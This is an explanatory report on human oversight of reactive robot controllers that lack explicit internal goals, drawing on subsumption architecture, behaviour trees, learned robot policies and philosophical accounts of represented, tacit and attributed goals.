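# Oversight of reactive AI controllers that have no explicit internal objectives

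## Background: policies, goals and oversight

A controller is the part of a machine that turns sensor readings into motor commands. Some controllers store a description of an outcome, predict where various courses of action would lead, and choose one that leads to that outcome. A reactive controller chooses each action from its current input and little or no memory, without storing a desired outcome or comparing predicted futures. *Behavior-Based Control*, a set of university lecture slides by Dellaert, quotes a stricter definition from the roboticist Ron Arkin, which rules out any "intervening abstract representations or time history", and a looser one from Tucker Balch, which allows a minimal amount of stored state. Many real machines fit only the looser definition. For example, a robot doll in the slides cries when it is "lonely", which it tracks with a countdown timer, a form of stored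 state.

Dellaert's plainest example is a robot lawn mower. It drives about at random, turns away when it bumps into something or reaches the wire around the lawn, and stops if it tilts. These rules all run at once and none of them refers to cut grass, yet the owner still gets a mown lawn. Such a machine is awkward to oversee, because an overseer would naturally ask first what it is trying to do, and it may contain no goal that answers the question.

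By late 2026 controllers of this general kind run much more demanding hardware. *Learning Multi-Phase Robot Loco-Manipulation via Phase-Conditioned Policy Optimization* (2026) describes how humanoid robotics has moved from solving optimisation problems over a physical model of the body to using policies that engineers train in simulation. A policy is the rule, written or learned, that maps what a system observes to what it does. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReflexArc*, run one such policy fifty times a second on the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, and add a touch reflex beneath it. At that rate, up to 20 milliseconds can pass between a blow and the next policy update, so the reflex bypasses the policy and reaches the motors within 10 milliseconds. When they delayed the same reflex by 20 milliseconds, the contact impulse was 2.15 times as large. They regard the design as an old one, since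 early layered robots also put fast reactive behaviours underneath slower controllers.

These machines come closer than the mower to having explicit objectives. The G1's policy receives a target motion as part of its input, and the reflex finds its withdrawal pose by solving a small optimisation problem in under 4 milliseconds. A reactive layer may also operate under a planner. *WB-RSI* (2026) places a planner on top of a whole-body controller whose parameters no longer change. The planner uses a world model to predict the effects of actions.

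### Policies, rewards and planning

An observation is what the controller receives from its sensors at one moment, and an action is what it sends out. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, defines a policy in general as a mapping from the whole history of observations and actions, together with a task, to a probability for each possible action. Omitting the task, this is π(a | o₀, a₀, o₁, …, oₜ). A purely reactive controller is the special case π(a | oₜ), which uses only the latest observation. A policy that takes a task as an input can do many jobs, with someone outside it supplying the goal each time, whereas a controller with one fixed job has no such input.

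Reward is a number that scores each step during training. Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy to raise the expected total reward over a run. In Zhu's formulation, the reward depends on the true state of the world, but the policy may receive information about only part of that state. The reward can therefore depend on facts that the controller never senses.

Methods for learning from reward fall into two broad groups, model-based and model-free. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes model-based learning as a two-stage process of estimating how the environment responds and what it rewards, then planning with that estimate. Planning means forming possible courses of action and evaluating their predicted consequences. Model-free methods learn values or a policy directly, which saves memory because they don't store a full description of the environment. *Principles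 of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, divides model-free methods into value-based methods, which learn how much reward to expect and derive the policy from those estimates, and policy optimisation, which adjusts the policy's own parameters.

Suppose a delivery cart repeatedly leaves a post room and can turn left or right each time. The left route is short and earns 10 points, while the right route earns 6. A value-based, model-free learner keeps an estimate of the reward for each turn. After each trip, it moves the estimate for the turn it took a tenth of the way towards the reward it received. The estimates eventually settle near 10 and 6, and the cart turns left. Then someone locks a door on the left route, and trips that way earn nothing. The left estimate drops to 9, then 8.1, 7.3, 6.6 and 5.9, so the cart wastes five trips before it turns right. A model-based learner has stored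 a record that the left route goes through that door. After one wasted trip, it corrects the record, runs its planner again and turns right. If the engineers had switched off learning before someone locked the door, the model-free cart would keep turning left indefinitely.

"Model-free" describes how a system learns, and the trained system may still contain a model of its environment. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) gives evidence that value-based agents trained on a rich enough set of goals encode an accurate world model.

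The locked door is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the situations a system was built or trained for and those it meets later. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) lists some physical causes (people who get in the way, materials that a robot's limbs cannot handle, mechanical wear) and treats such shifts as often inevitable. Zhu describes two more causes. A simulator never quite matches reality, and a policy that learned by copying demonstrations can make small errors that gradually lead it into situations its training data hardly covered.

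### A robot that steers towards light

This report uses a deliberately simple, invented example of a small robot that roams an office and samples the air. It runs three layers of behaviour in parallel. One avoids obstacles by turning away from anything close. Another wanders, driving forward and changing direction at random. The third steers towards the brightest light, but only when the battery is low. Under a fixed order of priority, obstacle avoidance controls the motors whenever something is close; otherwise, light-steering controls them if the battery is low, and wandering does if it is not. The charging dock sits under a bright lamp. It is a flat plate, too low for the obstacle sensors to detect, with a catch that holds the robot until the battery is full.

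This is layered control. Its best-known form, subsumption, dates from 1986. Dellaert's slides show nearly the same stack of layers (run away, wander, move to light), but without the battery condition.

While a blind covers the office window, the lamp is the brightest thing in the room and the robot reaches the dock every time. Anyone who watched it for a week would say that it goes to the charger when it needs to. When someone raises the blind on a sunny afternoon, the window becomes brighter than the lamp. The next time the battery runs low, the robot drives to the window, turns away from the wall beneath it, steers back towards the glass, and repeats this until the battery is flat. The robot misses the dock because the room has changed, although every part still works and every layer has followed its rule.

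Animals have rules like this too. A hungry Arctic tern chick pecks at its parent's beak to be fed, and Dellaert explains that it finds the beak by going for the largest red spot in view. In the nest, that spot is nearly always on a parent, but a graduate student can also get the chick to peck at a piece of red construction paper.

### Where a goal can sit

When people speak of a machine's goal, they may mean its designers' requirement, the reward used to train it, or something in the running controller. The office robot's designers want it to keep itself charged, and that goal is in their minds and their documents. They used no reward, because they wrote the rules by hand.

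Suppose a second team trains a small neural network for the same job, in a simulated office that has a lamp over the dock and no window. The training program gives a reward of one point each time the robot docks with a low battery. Model-free training could well produce a network that turns the wheels towards the brightest light whenever the battery is low. The network's only inputs are light, distance and battery level, and it need not represent the dock. Although the requirement and the reward are both about charging, the running controller contains no goal.

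In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) distinguish what a system is optimised to do, which they call its purpose, from what it optimises for, if anything. They count a system as an optimiser only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective explicitly represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. They also note that once training ends, a system's actions no longer depend on the training objective, and that the trained system need not have an objective of its own. Their standard is demanding, since a controller that reads a stored target without searching would not meet it, and there are other tests for whether a controller has a goal.

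Unlike the office robot, which has no model for scoring outcomes, a controller can have an explicit internal objective. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a policy that uses one learned model to predict what state each action would lead to, and a learned reward model to score the predicted trajectories. The reward model is a goal that an engineer could identify. If that goal is wrong, improving the predictions can make matters worse, because the policy then plans more competently towards it.

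In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argues that training an agent on a reward does not necessarily make it want that reward. Turner quotes well-known texts that describe the agent's job as maximising reward, and considers them misleading. In the model-free methods that Turner has in mind, reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations, and the resulting habits need not include a desire for reward. One objection is that training selects for policies that earn a lot of reward, so it should produce policies that pursue reward. Turner replies that training selects just as strongly for pursuing whatever reliably accompanies reward. For example, if the agent earns reward only by reaching a certain place, and that place is the only red object around, then training selects equally for reaching red objects.

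Hubinger and colleagues describe a similar case, a maze in which every door is red during training, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn identical scores. The lamp and the dock are related in the same way. Turner also predicts that even very capable agents will probably not mainly value reward, and he strongly disagrees with people who expect that they will. One reply to his essay partly agrees but doubts the details. The office robot has a small reactive controller, so the argument about it does not depend on this prediction. It requires only that nothing copies the reward function from the training program into the robot.

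Hubinger and colleagues name two alignment problems that follow from this division. Outer alignment is the problem of making the training objective match what the designers intended. Inner alignment is the problem of making the trained system's objective match the training objective. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, warn that a learned system can pursue an undesired goal even when its specification is correct. Although the robot still ends up at the window, its controller has no internal objective to compare with the training objective, so inner alignment in the strict sense does not apply.

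### What oversight usually takes for granted

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when necessary. The definition responds in part to Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires people to oversee high-risk systems. The paper adds that overseers need enough understanding to recognize when to intervene and enough control to do so. *Beyond Procedural Compliance* (2025) explicitly includes understanding in its description of oversight as the capacity to monitor, interpret and intervene. Someone must also decide beforehand what the system is supposed to do. Oversight therefore involves three tasks: specification (stating what people want), monitoring (watching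 what happens) and interpretability (explaining why it happens).

Policies, goals and oversight all appear in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda from more than 100 contributors in 13 countries. It cites a common definition of alignment, which requires an AI's goals, values and behaviours to match what people intended, but acknowledges that scientists still largely don't understand what coherent goals, if any, today's most advanced systems have. In practice, alignment research therefore works on behaviour. Those systems may have goals that nobody has found, whereas anyone can read the office robot's three rules and see that they contain no goal.

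The same document gives a robotic lawn mower as an example of a machine that is autonomous but easy to control, because it lacks generality and intelligence. This explanation does not involve goals, so the example does not directly support the idea that lacking a goal makes a machine safe.

Specification is difficult even when a system has a goal, because a system that rigidly optimises for the literal statement can satisfy it and still fail the user. One remedy in the Singapore Consensus is the assistance game, in which the AI system infers the user's goals and acts on them. This assumes the system can store a goal, which the office robot cannot do. Its designers can write "stay charged" in a document, but they cannot enter it into the robot. Instead, they can change a rule, a threshold or the room, and then check whether the robot stays charged.

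Monitors can watch a system's inputs, its outputs, its internal activity and, with language models, its written reasoning. A plan or written reasoning can reveal a bad course of action before the system takes it. A reactive controller forms no plan, so the monitor has only its readings, its commands and their consequences to work with. Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as comparison with benchmarks such as performance thresholds, which works with or without a goal if somebody picks the right threshold. For example, an alarm at five per cent battery would detect the problem with the robot at the window. Nobody can review fifty commands a second, so much of the human work has to happen at what Gaube and colleagues call the systemic level, where people study records over days or weeks and then redesign or retrain the system. A colleague who carries the stranded robot back to its dock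 is overseeing it in real time, while an office manager who notices that it strands only on sunny afternoons and lowers the blind is overseeing it at the systemic level.

Interpretability researchers often look inside a network for things that correspond to concepts people care about. The Singapore Consensus gives deception and malice as examples, and says it is unclear how much the newer techniques improve on simpler ones. Researchers who search a network for a goal assume that it contains one. The robot at the window turned left because its battery reading was low and its left light sensor read higher than its right. This explanation fully accounts for the movement without mentioning a goal, but it does not explain to the office manager why the robot did so well all winter. That explanation requires the lamp, the dock and the lowered blind, which are all outside the controller.

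## How layered reactive controllers produce competent behaviour

The office robot's layers follow a design by Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Most mobile robots of the early 1980s sensed their surroundings, built a model of them, planned a course through the model, and then moved. One pass through these stages often took one to five minutes or more, as Brooks recalls in *New Approaches to Robotics*. The robot also couldn't run until engineers had built every stage.

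Brooks (1986), in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, divided a robot's control system by behaviour. Level 0 is avoiding contact with objects. Level 1 adds aimless wandering, level 2 adds heading for distant places that look reachable, and the list continues to level 7, reasoning about how objects behave. Each level gets a layer of control that completes the path from sensors to motors. Engineers build and debug layer 0, then never alter it. They add layer 1, which can read layer 0's data and inject its own into layer 0, and add higher layers in the same way. By 1986 Brooks had built levels 0 and 1 and part of level 2.

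### Modules, wires and timers

A layer consists of small modules, each of which is a finite state machine. The machine is always in one of a short list of named states and moves between them by fixed rules. Brooks "augmented" the machines with timers and variables that hold data. In any state, a module sends a message, changes a stored variable, branches on a test, or waits for a message or a time limit. No module needed more than sixteen states.

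Modules send each other messages along fixed wires. Each input holds only the latest message, so a new message overwrites an unread one. The modules share no memory, and no central program coordinates them.

Higher layers affect lower ones through suppression and inhibition. In suppression, one module sends a message over a wire to another module's input, where it replaces the usual messages for a fixed time. In inhibition, the wire leads to the other module's output, and the message blocks that output for a fixed time without replacing it. The lower layer keeps computing in either case. If the higher layer fails to produce a message in time, the lower layer's output goes through again, so the robot loses some competence but keeps moving sensibly.

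### A few seconds of conflict

Suppose Brooks's robot is wandering under layers 0 and 1, with a table close on its left. The timings in this example are invented, but the modules and wires come from the 1986 paper.

Wander, a layer 1 module that produces a new heading about every ten seconds, first sends "straight ahead". In layer 0, Feelforce treats each sonar echo as a repulsive force that weakens with the square of the distance, and adds the forces up. A table on the robot's left produces a push to the right, which reaches two modules. Runaway, in layer 0, sends a command to turn directly away from the table. Avoid, in layer 1, adds the push to Wander's heading and sends a command to bear slightly right. Both commands go to the same input on the module that turns the robot, but Avoid's wire suppresses Runaway's command, so the robot bears slightly right. The controller never compares the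 two commands. Brooks wired Avoid's command to take precedence, which is reasonably safe because Avoid's sum already includes the push from the table.

One second later the robot is driving forward, and the Turn module ignores all messages until the movement ends. At two seconds someone steps into the robot's path. Runaway's command to retreat has no effect. But Collide, another layer 0 module, sends a halt signal to the Forward module whenever the sonars detect something directly ahead. Brooks describes no wire that would let a higher layer interfere with this signal, so it gets through and the robot stops.

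The stop resets Turn, so it can accept commands again. If Avoid's suppression period has ended, Runaway's next command gets through and the robot moves away from the person. Otherwise, the robot stays still until the period ends or Avoid sends a new command. The robot can therefore respond differently to the same person in the same place, depending on a timer that people in the room can't see.

Layer 2 looks for corridors of free space. One of its modules inhibits Wander so that the robot keeps still during the search, and another then sends headings that replace Wander's at Avoid's input. When people walked in front of the robot, it took detours but still reached its destination. Sometimes a sonar error put the destination behind a wall. The pull of the destination and the push of the wall then nearly cancelled, and Avoid issued no command. The robot stayed still until a module that detects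 idleness, but does not test for walls, started a new search.

Brooks reports that the physical robot ran under layer 0 for several hours without a collision, but adds that the moving obstacles were deliberately kept slow. This early demonstration included no comparison with another controller.

Accounts of subsumption differ on which layer has priority. *Brooks - behaviour languages*, a 1994 survey page, gives lower layers precedence. The office robot and the halt signal both work this way, but elsewhere in the 1986 design higher layers suppress lower ones. An overseer therefore has to check the particular wire to know which behaviour will take priority.

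### What Brooks rejected

Layer 2 makes it harder to say that these robots have no goals. One of its modules receives an angle to turn and a distance to travel, which the 1986 paper calls a goal, and steers until the robot's estimated position is close to that goal. In *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks (1991) acknowledges that this robot, Allen, had a non-reactive layer that selected a goal to head towards, but he points out that this layer used the same sort of machinery as the reactive layers, with no central controller.

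Brooks rejected the central world model, the central reasoning system and the symbols it manipulated in traditional artificial intelligence, along with "explicit representations of goals within the machine". In an earlier essay, he had called representation "the wrong unit of abstraction" for the bulkiest parts of intelligent systems, a line quoted in the historical review *Intelligence without Representation*. Critics took the essay to forbid all representation. Brooks calls this criticism invalid because he had allowed each layer to extract the aspects of the world it needed. He accepts partial models, and also memory, since a subsumption system "can certainly have state".

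Brooks's favourite evidence is Toto, a robot that Maja Mataric built in his laboratory. Toto wandered around offices, storing landmarks as it found them. Each landmark had its own small group of state machines, linked to the groups for neighbouring landmarks. To send Toto somewhere, a higher layer "excited" the group for that place. The excitation spread from neighbour to neighbour, adding up distance, until it reached the group for Toto's current location, where it indicated which way to go. Brooks concludes that subsumption systems can have expectations, plans and goals without central or symbolic representations.

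The rejection of explicit goals and the claim that such systems can have goals appear on neighbouring pages, and they are consistent only if "explicit" means something like a symbol that a general-purpose reasoner can manipulate. On a more ordinary reading, Toto has a stored goal, because an engineer could identify the destination from the excited landmark before the robot set off. So knowing that a controller uses subsumption is not enough to tell whether it contains a goal.

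### Compiled goals, ranked rules and behaviour trees

Stan Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling, at the research institute SRI International, used explicit goals to design controllers that did not themselves contain those goals, which they called situated automata. Brooks describes their work on Flakey, a robot that operated in SRI's ordinary offices. The programmer wrote goals for the robot and a formal account of how its sensors and motors related to the world. A compiler then did the symbolic reasoning in advance and produced a network of logic gates and delay elements. The compiler's input included rules of the form "to achieve φ, when ψ holds, do α". In the finished circuit, the signal for ψ switches on α, and the goal φ need not appear anywhere.

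The programs were provably correct, provided that the description of the sensors and motors was accurate. Brooks notes this weakness, and adds that compilation could become too slow as programs grew. The compiled circuit has no explicit goal, but an overseer can still find the goal in the source file. Oversight is much harder for someone who has only the circuit.

Nilsson, in *Teleo-Reactive Programs for Agent Control*, keeps the goal in view as the first line of the program. A teleo-reactive program is a ranked list of rules, each with a condition and an action. The controller continuously checks all the conditions and performs the action of the highest one that is true. The top condition is the goal, and its action is to do nothing. Suppose the office robot had a contact sensor for its dock. Its charging behaviour could then be:

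1. On the dock → do nothing.
2. Brightest light straight ahead → drive forward.
3. Otherwise → turn.

Nilsson calls such a list universal if it has two properties. The first is completeness, which means that some condition is always true, as the "otherwise" guarantees. The second is the regression property, which means that each action below the top line normally brings about a condition higher up if it continues for as long as its own condition is the highest true one. Turning eventually brings the light straight ahead, and driving forward eventually brings the robot onto the dock. A universal list always reaches its goal if there are no errors of sensing or execution.

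When someone raises the blind, the robot still senses the light correctly and drives correctly, but driving towards the brightest light no longer leads to the dock. The second rule has lost the regression property even though the program has not changed. The property depends on the room as well as the list of rules, so any proof about the program needs assumptions about the room.

Nilsson's programs can also take parameters. The program goto(loc) stops if the robot's position equals loc, moves if the robot is facing loc, and otherwise rotates. It reads a stored destination on every cycle but never predicts anything. A controller with three rules can therefore store a goal without planning.

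Such programs recover well from interference. In Nilsson's simulations, robots built structures out of bars, and if another robot did part of the job, the first carried on from there. This robustness also made debugging harder, because programs with mistakes sometimes worked rather well and caused trouble only when a programmer used them inside a larger program. Good performance in ordinary use is therefore weak evidence that a program's rules are right.

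Bryson and Stein, in *Modularity and Design in Reactive Intelligence*, describe a similar structure, which they call a basic reactive plan. In their example, an agent has to hold a blue block. Its rules, in order of priority, are: if holding a blue block, finish; if holding anything else, drop it; if looking at a stack with blue in it, grasp the top block; if blue is in view, look at it. With a red block on top of a blue one, the agent looks, grasps the red block, drops it, looks again, grasps the blue block and finishes. If a clumsy grasp knocks the red block off, the agent skips the unnecessary steps. The rules produce both sequences without anyone having written either one out.

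A plan like this can also repeat a failing action indefinitely, so Bryson and Stein let the designer limit the number of retries for each step. A limit would have stopped the office robot from driving at the window until its battery was flat, but it would not have helped the robot find the dock.

Behaviour trees came from video games, where programmers used them to control characters, and roboticists later adopted them. A signal called a tick enters at the root of the tree many times a second and passes down to the leaves, which are tests and actions. Each leaf returns success, failure or "running". A sequence node runs its branches in order until one fails or is still running, while a fallback node runs them in order until one succeeds or is still running. The office robot's tree would have a fallback node at the root with three branches: turn away if something is close, steer towards light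 if the battery is low, and otherwise wander. Each tick starts again from the first branch, so an obstacle interrupts steering towards light almost immediately.

In 2017 Michele Colledanchise and Petter Ögren showed that behaviour trees generalise the subsumption architecture. Every branch of a behaviour tree returns one of the same three results, so an engineer can replace one branch without changing the branches around it. Engineers can also see which branch is active. Like a subsumption architecture, a behaviour tree need not contain a statement of its overall purpose.

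### The engineering record

Herbert was a subsumption robot that searched offices for soda cans and brought them back. It was part of the work behind Connell's MIT thesis, *A colony architecture for an artificial creature* (1989). According to Brooks, Herbert kept no internal state for longer than three seconds, and its behaviours did not send each other messages. They coordinated by sensing physical changes instead. When the robot stopped in front of a can, the arm's behaviours detected that the wheels had stopped and began moving the arm. When something broke an infrared beam between the fingers, the hand closed. A person could therefore hand Herbert a can, and it would carry on as if it had found the can itself.

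The robot Herbert had no map for the journey home. It followed rules such as "when passing through a door southbound, turn left", and the distance between its fingers determined which set of rules applied. When it held a can, it followed the set that retraced its path, and onlookers thought it was planning routes.

Brooks reports that the can-collecting robot Herbert made over a hundred successful pickups, ran some tens of trials of finding cans, navigated for many hours, and did the whole task once, in a final run. Gat, in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, calls Herbert "very unreliable" and finds no record that it ever completed a retrieval flawlessly. The two accounts agree that the parts worked and differ only over the complete run, which may have succeeded without being flawless. Some of the unreliability came from the hardware rather than the architecture, since Herbert's chips worked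 loose from their sockets at least every fifteen minutes on average. But one success is weak evidence for a method of combining behaviours, and Gat adds that no later subsumption robot matched Herbert's capabilities.

Gat suspects that subsumption lacks ways to manage complexity, and quotes Ralph Hartley and Frank Pipitone, who had tried to use it and found that it was not modular enough. Higher layers interfere with the internal workings of lower ones, so engineers cannot design the layers separately, and even a small change to a low-level behaviour or to the vehicle means redesigning the whole controller. Communication through the world often failed too, because very similar situations could call for different actions depending on context. They also found cases where a lower layer should override a higher one.

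Gat compares Herbert with Tooth, a small robot from 1989 that collected styrofoam cups and took them to a light-bulb beacon. Tooth's upper layers sent input or advice to the lower ones instead of overriding their internal signals. Tooth and an outdoor successor ran dozens of trials without failing. Gat admits that Herbert had the harder job, since it used a vision system to find its cans, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the architecture. Tooth was also limited to one task unless someone rewrote its program.

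Bryson and Stein argue that the reactive movement succeeded because giving up planning and explicit representations forced researchers to put their effort into design, and because the movement made modularity fashionable. The usual explanation credits the lack of planning and representations itself. In their view, human designers do most of the hard work in artificial intelligence. This is compatible with Hartley and Pipitone's complaint that dividing a robot by ability was a good idea, but letting one ability interfere with the internal wiring of another was a poor way to carry it out. Separate modules also need a way to settle priorities, and *Cross Paradigm Analysis of Autonomous Agent Architecture* warns that priorities become difficult to specify if designers avoid sequences and hierarchies.

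At least three groups arrived at a similar remedy at about the same time. Their robots had a reactive controller at the bottom, a slow planner at the top and a sequencer in between that selected which behaviour the controller should run. Gat explains the division by what each part stores. The controller stores almost nothing, the sequencer stores memories, and the planner stores predictions about the future. Gat also wants controllers to "fail cognizantly", which means that a behaviour may fail but should always detect when it has. Nothing in the office robot detects failure, such as when it has been steering towards light for ten minutes and its battery is still falling.

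In a three-layer robot, someone can give the top layer a goal without rewriting the bottom layer. Brooks thought that hybrids that put symbolic reasoning on a reactive base only postponed the limitations of the reasoning system a little. He expected his own approach to extend to human intelligence. Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, agreed that a startling amount of intelligent activity needs no reasoning, but argued that there is a limit to what a creature without concepts can do. Hybrids have the better engineering record for robots that have to take on new tasks.

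### Learned policies that take an instruction

By 2025 much of the effort in robotics had moved to learned policies called vision-language-action models. These networks take camera images, an instruction in ordinary language and usually the positions of the robot's joints, and produce motor commands. Google DeepMind popularised the name in 2023 with RT-2, a model already trained on images and text that was trained further to output robot movements in the same way as words.

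The basic version is reactive in most respects. It maps current camera images and a sentence to the next motor commands, and it need not compare possible futures. A person supplies the sentence, so the same network can fold a shirt or clear a table. But many of these policies react more slowly than Brooks's robots did. π0, which the company Physical Intelligence released in 2024, produces a chunk of up to fifty commands at a time. If a robot executes fifty commands a second and carries out 25 of them before it looks again, it moves for half a second based on old images. During that time, a separate mechanism has to stop the robot if a hand gets in the way.

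Large models are also too slow to drive motors directly, so several companies pair a large network with a smaller, faster one. In Helix, which the humanoid-robot company Figure announced in February 2025, a model with seven billion parameters processes the images and the instruction seven to nine times a second. It produces a vector, a list of numbers that summarises what matters for the task. A much smaller network reads the latest vector along with fresh images and sends commands 200 times a second. NVIDIA's GR00T N1, from March 2025, has a similar pair.

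The arrangement resembles Tooth's more than Herbert's, since the slow part supplies an input to the fast part and does not override its output. It also resembles the three-layer hybrids, but engineers wrote the signals in those robots and could look up what each one meant, whereas nobody assigned meanings to the numbers in Helix's vector. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5, from September 2025, is easier to follow because an overseer can read what one part sends to the other. One model reasons about the task, breaks it into steps, and passes each step in ordinary language to another model that moves the robot.

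Work from 2026 adds a planner at the top of the stack (WB-RSI) and a touch reflex at the bottom (the G1). The reflex bypasses the policy, much as Collide's halt signal bypassed layer 1. Such a robot can be reactive in some parts and not in others.

The instruction is the most visible goal in these systems, but it affects the motors only as far as training has made the motor commands depend on it. If every training run in a certain kitchen involved putting cups in the sink, the network could have learned to do that in that kitchen whatever the instruction. Its log would show behaviour that matched the instructions until someone asked for a cup to be put in the cupboard.

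## Represented, tacit and attributed goals

An engineer can ask the kitchen robot to put a cup in the cupboard, changing only the instruction, and watch whether it does the new job as capably as the old one. Experiments like this can show whether a system has a goal, but people use the word "goal" for three different things, and each needs its own test.

### Definitions and tests

A represented goal is a distinct internal state that stands for an outcome and that the system reads when it chooses actions. To test for one, an engineer swaps that state for another, leaves everything else alone, and checks whether the system now competently seeks a different outcome. Nilsson's goto(loc) program passes, because a robot running it will drive to whatever reachable point the engineer stores. The office robot has no such state to swap. Raising its low-battery threshold from 20 to 40 per cent only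 makes it steer towards the same light sooner.

AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong gives a notation for this in *An algorithm with preferences*. An algorithm al(u) has a separate variable u for the system's goal, while a plain al does not. An observer can still split a plain algorithm on paper into a method and a goal, al = al₁(u₁). Armstrong calls this interpretation, and more than one split may fit. For example, the office robot's charging rule could be "steer towards u", where u is the brightest light, or "look for u under the brightest light", where u is the dock. Both versions send the same commands to the wheels. The swap test avoids this ambiguity because the engineer has to find u in the machine.

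Some cases are borderline. If an engineer reversed the office robot's steering rule, the robot would competently find the darkest corner. Pattie Maes (1994), in *Modeling Adaptive Autonomous Agents*, classifies goals as explicit or implicit, and holds that changing an implicit goal requires reprogramming the agent. Reversing the rule looks like reprogramming, but the programmer might have stored the steering direction as a setting of +1 or −1, in which case the same change would only require editing one number. It seems best to treat the distinction as a matter of degree. The steering setting allows two outcomes, while loc allows as many as there are places to go.

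A tacit goal is an outcome that a system's rules reliably bring about though no internal state represents it. Maes's implicit goals are of this kind, and one of her examples is a wall-following robot that Maja Mataric built. One module steers towards the wall when the robot is too far from it, and another steers away when the robot is too close. The robot follows the wall because of the two modules' combined effect, though neither module does so alone. The test for a tacit goal is whether the outcome persists when circumstances change. If someone pushes the robot off its line, for instance, it should return to roughly the same distance from the wall.

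The result depends on which circumstances the tester varies. The office robot reaches its dock from any corner, around a moved chair, and after a colleague picks it up and turns it around. It still finds the dock if someone moves the lamp and the dock together, but if someone moves only the lamp, the robot goes to the lamp. "Reaches the brightest light" therefore remains true under more changes than "reaches the dock", and describes the tacit goal better. The test is also easy to pass. A marble dropped anywhere in a bowl ends up at the bottom, so passing shows that a system reliably reaches an outcome, but not that it thinks.

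An attributed goal is one that an observer assigns to a system because doing so predicts its behaviour. In *True Believers* (1981), the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who gave the best-known account of this practice, distinguishes three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, the observer uses its material and the laws of physics. From the design stance, the observer assumes that it will work as its designer intended, which is how people know when an alarm clock will ring without opening it. If the clock is in conditions it wasn't designed for, such as being filled with liquid helium, the observer has to go back to physics. From the intentional stance, the observer treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

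Dennett argues that any system whose behaviour the intentional strategy predicts reliably and in great quantity is "in the fullest sense" a believer. He holds that beliefs are objective, but that an observer can discern them only by using the strategy. He applies it to people, clams and even lightning, which an electrician once described to him as wanting to find the best way to ground.

The test for an attributed goal is whether it predicts behavior better than a description of the mechanism, and much depends on what counts as better. Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, distinguishes two reasons for talking about wants. The observer may not know the mechanism, or the goal may group episodes that have nothing else in common. Bennett thinks only the second reason makes talk of wants legitimate, and he calls this the unity condition. If a sea animal waves its tentacles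 and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical, one rule linking a stimulus to a movement covers everything it does, and "it wants food" adds nothing. If another animal gets food by many kinds of movement, in response to many kinds of stimulus, and the episodes share only the fact that it could do something to get food, then the goal captures a pattern that a list of triggers would miss.

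The office robot fails the unity condition because one rule ("when the battery is low, steer towards the brightest light") explains every trip it makes to the dock. Saying that "it wants to charge" is convenient in winter but leads to the wrong prediction on a sunny afternoon, when the rule correctly predicts that the robot will go to the brighter window. Observers often attribute goals to a large trained network because they can't follow its mechanism, which Bennett considers an insufficient reason.

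### The thermostat

John McCarthy was willing to ascribe three possible beliefs to a thermostat: that the room is too cold, too hot or all right. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) observes that ascribing mental qualities is most straightforward for machines whose structure people know, but most useful for machines whose structure they know very incompletely. Dennett also counts the thermostat as a believer, though a modest one, which turns off the boiler when it "believes" that the room has reached the desired temperature. Bennett does not, because one stimulus and one response cover everything the thermostat does.

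The swap test gives a different result from Bennett's. If someone turns the dial from 18 degrees to 21, the same device competently keeps the room at 21. The dial's position is a distinct state that stands for an outcome, and the switch depends on it, so an ordinary thermostat has a represented goal. A cut-out that opens at a temperature fixed by the shape of a metal strip has only a tacit one. Having a represented goal therefore doesn't require intelligence, and a system can have one even when describing it as wanting something explains no more than a simple rule does.

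Varying the circumstances also shows what the thermostat controls. The room stays at 21 degrees through a cold night and a crowded party. But if someone puts a candle next to the sensor, the boiler stays off and the rest of the room gets cold. The thermostat keeps its sensor at 21 degrees, which normally keeps the room at 21 as well.

### A queen that comes out early

Dennett heard the designer of a chess program criticise a rival program by saying, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent could usually count on being able to chase that queen. Yet the program contained no statement that the queen should come out early. Dennett took the case to show that people can usefully describe a system as believing something that it does not represent.

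In *Inexplicit Information*, Cummins (1986) considers several ways the tendency could have arisen. One is that the rival program represents the goal, but only while it is running. Its code might contain a rule that, in certain positions, sets up the goal of bringing out the highest-rated piece. Early in a game that piece is the queen, so the running program repeatedly stores "deploy the queen" although nobody wrote those words. Cummins finds this case boring because the goal is then an ordinary represented one. The case matters for oversight because an overseer who searched only the source code would miss the goal, but would find it in a record of the program's memory.

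The tendency could instead come from the order in which the program considers moves. Suppose that, to avoid using the queen too early, it checks its lowest-rated pieces first and turns to the queen only if no other piece has an acceptable move. Its scoring favours aggressive moves, because the designer had the middle and end of the game in mind. Few opening moves are aggressive, so the other pieces' moves score badly and the program soon reaches the queen.

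The program's tendency to bring its queen out early could also depend on its opponents. It might have poor tactics for controlling the centre, which good players exploit until only a queen move can save its knights. Cummins remarks that in this case, bringing the queen out early is really the opponent's goal.

Or the code might contain the plain instruction "if it is early in the game, deploy the queen". Even then, Cummins denies that the program believes it should do so. It executes the rule without representing it, much as a rubber band stretches when pulled. The program does represent the position of the pieces, since it stores that information and can reason from it. The code may be stored on a disk, but only the interpreter that runs the program reads it. This distinction also helps with the borderline cases of the swap test. A state counts as a represented goal if the controller itself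 reads it, not merely because other software does.

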